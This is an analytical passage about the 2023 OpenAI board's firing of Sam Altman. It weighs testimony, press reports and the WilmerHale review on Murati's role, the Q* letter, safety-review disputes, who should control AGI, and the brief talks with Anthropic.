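Her messages to Microsoft suggest the same thing. She told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the board's Sunday statement defending the firing. Early on Monday she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked "For real this time?", she replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition". This was the employees' letter, which among other things accused the board of acting "against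 the best interests of the company" by replacing Murati. Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public show of support, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing. She said Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The texts show that Murati was unsupportive, but "passive" is wrong after Sunday evening, since Hagey's book describes her as leading a revolt by then. Toner may have been describing the first day or two, or only how Murati behaved towards the board. Whether Murati was opportunistic depends on when she chose her side, and her texts with Altman start too late to show that.

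Murati said under oath that she made her choice because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever gave the same reason for changing sides, though he had heard the warning from the executive team, which included Murati. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said she had felt clear about each decision because she was protecting the mission and the team. Reports differ on what she said had saved the company. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026), she credited Altman's return. According to *Mira Murati steps back into the spotlight, carefully* (2026), she said her own involvement had prevented the collapse.

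The danger was real, since almost the entire staff threatened to leave, but it came partly from the people who warned of it. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not been ready to break it up. A similar objection applies to Murati, who feared that the staff would walk out and then put her name first on the letter threatening it. She seems to have doubted that the threat would work, at least on the Sunday night. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the letter, she told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

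## How much safety concerns counted

Some people who say the board fired Altman over AI safety mean that a particular product or discovery frightened the directors. Others mean that the directors thought OpenAI was moving too fast. Toner and McCauley have instead argued that the board could not judge how careful OpenAI was because it could not trust what Altman told it. That complaint could be fair even if everything OpenAI released was harmless. Much of the confusion since 2023 comes from treating a denial of one of these claims as a denial of all three.

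### The Q* letter

On 22 November 2023, just after the deal to bring Altman back, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the letter was one of several grievances the board had. Reuters linked the letter to Q*, a project whose model could solve some maths problems at the level of a schoolchild, which some researchers saw as a step towards machines that reason. Reuters had not seen the letter. An unnamed source soon told The Verge that the board had never received one and that research progress had nothing to do with the firing.

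The project was real. Altman called the news of it an "unfortunate leak", and journalists later traced OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models back to it. But no public evidence connects the project to the board's decision. Nobody has published the letter, and Fortune (2024) reported that Toner has disputed the idea that a technical advance frightened the directors.

Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for such a connection, because his 2024 complaint argued that Q* had a strong claim to be artificial general intelligence (AGI). Q* does not come up in the published pages of Sutskever's deposition, or in the list of incidents that a lawyer put to McCauley, but those pages have large gaps, so its absence proves little. The timing is a better objection. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and the directors were discussing it seriously by late October, so a letter might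 have hurried them but can't have started the process.

### The pace of development

In *The Atlantic* on 19 November, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described the firing as the climax of a struggle between two camps at OpenAI, one eager to sell products quickly and the other afraid that AI could endanger humanity. Two days later, in a passage relayed by Common Dreams, *The New York Times* described more than a year of infighting, some of it over Altman's pursuit of commercial growth at the possible expense of safety.

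People who could ask the directors soon contradicted this. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, quoted a message sent to staff that weekend, which said that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and that the cause was a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board. Press reports attributed the message to Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who had spoken to the directors but had not taken part in their decision.

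Shear also denied on 20 November that safety was the specific cause. He wrote on X that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He said he would not have accepted without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. But Shear also threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, so he was probably repeating what they had told him. Denying a "specific" disagreement also does not rule out a more general one.

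WilmerHale reached the same conclusion in March 2024, after a far longer inquiry. According to the summary OpenAI published, the decision did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", or the company's finances. All three denials rest at least partly on the directors' own accounts. This is less of a weakness than usual, because the dispute is about what the directors were thinking. But they had a reason to play down any wish to slow the company, since they were trying to keep its staff from leaving.

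Evidence from the lawsuit lends some support to the two-camps theory. Before the firing, the board considered adding an AI safety expert, and the candidates included Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. In the deposition excerpts that Heath published, Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet and had contributed significantly to the deadlock. She remembered him generally proposing people from commercial start-ups instead. McCauley testified that the failure to add a safety expert "exacerbated our concerns".

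The directors and Altman disagreed about who should oversee OpenAI, but the people who fired him are harder to sort into a cautious camp. D'Angelo's company sold access to chatbots through Poe, which ran on models from OpenAI and its competitors. Sutskever worried about the dangers of advanced AI, but in 2022 he complained by text that OpenAI's open-source efforts were "not going far enough to really hurt stability", meaning the rival company Stability AI. His complaint suggests that he did not simply want everyone to slow down.

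Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, told the jury that the company had shifted from research towards products. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also reported that she conceded building AGI would probably take a lot of money. Her testimony is evidence that some employees worried about OpenAI becoming faster and more commercial. But she was not a director and could not say whether the same worry motivated the board.

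### Safety and the board's ability to oversee it

On the TED AI Show in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She said this left the directors unable to tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change, but she did not claim that any model was dangerous.

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024 that they had once hoped a company with OpenAI's structure could govern itself, but had concluded that self-governance would not withstand the pressure to make money and that governments had to step in. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they defended the firing on the grounds that the directors had to oversee the company independently and protect its "public-interest mission". They thought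 Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI.

Sutskever and D'Angelo did not sign the article, so it gives the views of only two of the four people who voted for the firing. By then D'Angelo sat on the new board, whose chair wrote the reply.

That reply appeared in *The Economist* a few days later. Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needed effective regulation but rejected the account of events at OpenAI. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement", and they quoted WilmerHale's sentence about product safety as proof. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

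Their experience of Altman in 2024 is weak evidence of how he had treated a different board before the firing. McCauley also had doubts about Taylor's independence. She testified that Altman had proposed him as a director before the crisis. She recalled that Taylor had himself raised his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him for a seat, though her account of the interview is secondhand.

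Taylor and Summers also overstated WilmerHale's finding. The firm had ruled out only concerns about *product* safety as a cause of the firing, not "any kind" of AI safety concern. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus accused the two men of attacking a strawman, the claim that an immediate safety concern caused the firing. The accusation is fair with respect to Toner and McCauley, neither of whom had claimed this.

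WilmerHale and the former directors seem to have been answering different questions. WilmerHale asked whether fear of OpenAI's products had caused the decision, while Toner complained that Altman's reports to the board were untrue. The firm's list of excluded reasons covers OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the board. WilmerHale could hardly have excluded those, because it also found that the directors had described their reasons accurately, and they had accused Altman of not being candid with the board.

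McCauley agreed under oath that six incidents had contributed to the firing. Three of them concerned safety reviews of OpenAI's models, and a fourth was the deadlock over a safety expert. A lawyer drew up this list and McCauley mostly answered yes, so the list may not reflect how she would have ranked her reasons. Still, many people would call a false statement about a safety review a safety concern. WilmerHale's sentence is compatible with her testimony only if "product safety" means the danger of the products themselves, and OpenAI's summary does not define the phrase. Someone who read only the summary would probably not guess that safety reviews had come up.

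The directors made the oversight argument from the start. Their first announcement said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". On 19 November they told staff, in a statement that Field quotes, that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. McCauley similarly testified in 2026 that the board's main way of overseeing the business was "being called into question" because the directors did not trust the information they received.

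They also distrusted Altman's treatment of directors who asked questions. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman and Brockman had suggested that D'Angelo leave the board, Altman citing a conflict of interest and Brockman saying that D'Angelo's role as a customer was causing confusion. She believed they were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4. That interpretation helps explain why a false report about a safety review might have alarmed her more than the model under review did.

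### The deployment safety board

The deployment safety board (DSB) was the internal OpenAI body that reviewed the risks of new models before release. Some accounts refer to a joint safety board that OpenAI set up with Microsoft, which seems to be the same body. Toner did not think its work was rigorous. She testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

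The accounts describe three separate incidents involving safety reviews, which press coverage sometimes conflates. The first occurred in the winter of 2022, when the directors were discussing three contested additions to GPT-4. According to Hagey, Altman told them that the safety board had approved all three, but when Toner asked for evidence, she found that it had approved only one. TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) describes this as a discovery that Altman had misrepresented the approvals. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the approvals was a factor in the firing.

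If Hagey is right, this is the former directors' best example, because one of them checked what Altman said against the evidence herself, without relying on Murati or Sutskever. But the approval records are not public, and Altman may have been careless rather than dishonest.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. Hagey writes that the independent directors heard about the test from an employee, just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. McCauley included Altman's failure to disclose the test among the board's reasons for firing him.

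Microsoft seems mainly responsible for the test itself. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises *The New Yorker*'s investigation, says that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. That would clear Altman of skipping the review, but it doesn't explain why he kept quiet about it. Campbell testified that the model posed no great risk but that the precedent was dangerous. She said OpenAI needed reliable habits before the technology became more powerful.

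The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is different because Altman's alleged false statement was to Murati. OpenAI announced Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She asked Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she said in the testimony Peters reported. She said no when asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

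Peters does not name the model, but a section of Sutskever's memo titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" is clearly about the same dispute. All its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. When Eddy questioned him in 2025, he did not know whether Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he admitted he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. McCauley had not seen the conversations either, but said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect".

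Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all describe the episode under oath, but only Murati knew about it firsthand, and even she did not hear what Kwon told Altman. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon might have put the matter differently to Altman and Murati. None of these accounts includes Kwon's own version, which would be the most useful.

The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer, Molo, made a more serious charge at the trial, contending that Altman released Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Murati's testimony supports the claim about the false statement but contradicts the claim about the release. Molo put the charge as a hypothetical to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk was paying. Assuming the facts were true, Schizer said a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion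 is therefore not evidence that the release happened that way.

Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", and the dispute over the review was one of her examples. She saw it as another case of a chief executive making her job harder by telling people different things, while McCauley saw it as a reason to doubt that the board could oversee the company. These views don't conflict. Murati could ask Kwon, but directors who met the staff only occasionally depended on what managers chose to tell them.

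### Who should control AGI

The directors also worried about what Altman might do with much more powerful technology. Murati texted him on the Sunday night that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". She was paraphrasing them, perhaps loosely, but she had just spoken to them and was writing in private. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever told another director he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button".

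These remarks are about safety in a broad sense. A director could think every current OpenAI product harmless and still not want Altman in charge of AGI. WilmerHale's sentence does not clearly rule out this view. By 2025 Sutskever doubted that choosing a better leader would be easy, though he may not have had this doubt in 2023. He testified that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would probably be skilled at using power, and that choosing such a person would be like "choosing between different politicians".

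Toner made her most notorious remark after the firing, at a meeting between the board and the company's executives. Sutskever recalled the executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly. The employees' letter of 20 November quoted a similar remark without naming her. Sutskever's sworn first-hand account leaves little doubt that she said something of the kind.

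Toner's meaning is less certain. She told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that she had been responding to what she took to be intimidation by a company lawyer, and had meant that the mission did not by definition require OpenAI to survive. This is a reasonable statement about the nonprofit's purpose. Sutskever also said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. Toner's remark shows how far she put the mission ahead of the company, but she made it after the vote, in an argument about whether to reverse the decision.

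The brief talks with Anthropic have attracted similar suspicion because Anthropic's founders presented it as more careful about safety than OpenAI. According to Sutskever, the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that this could have put Dario Amodei in charge. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner, whom he recalled as the most supportive.

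After the deposition came out, Toner denied in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* that she had made the call with Anthropic happen, and she disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. Her first denial does not directly contradict Sutskever's testimony, because he had said he did not know who approached whom, but their accounts of the directors' support do conflict. He was under oath and she was not, but he was describing other people's attitudes two years later, and she was one of those people. Neither disputes that the call took place. No public reply from Anthropic to his account has come to light, so the closest thing to its side of the story is still the 2023 reports that Amodei turned the board down.

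OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, seemed to be looking for an older connection to Anthropic. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and about its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. She also asked whether Anthropic had contacted any director that November. Sutskever had heard speculation but nothing definite. He said the merger proposal came up only after the firing. If the directors had planned all along to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would have had little reason to make Murati interim chief executive first.
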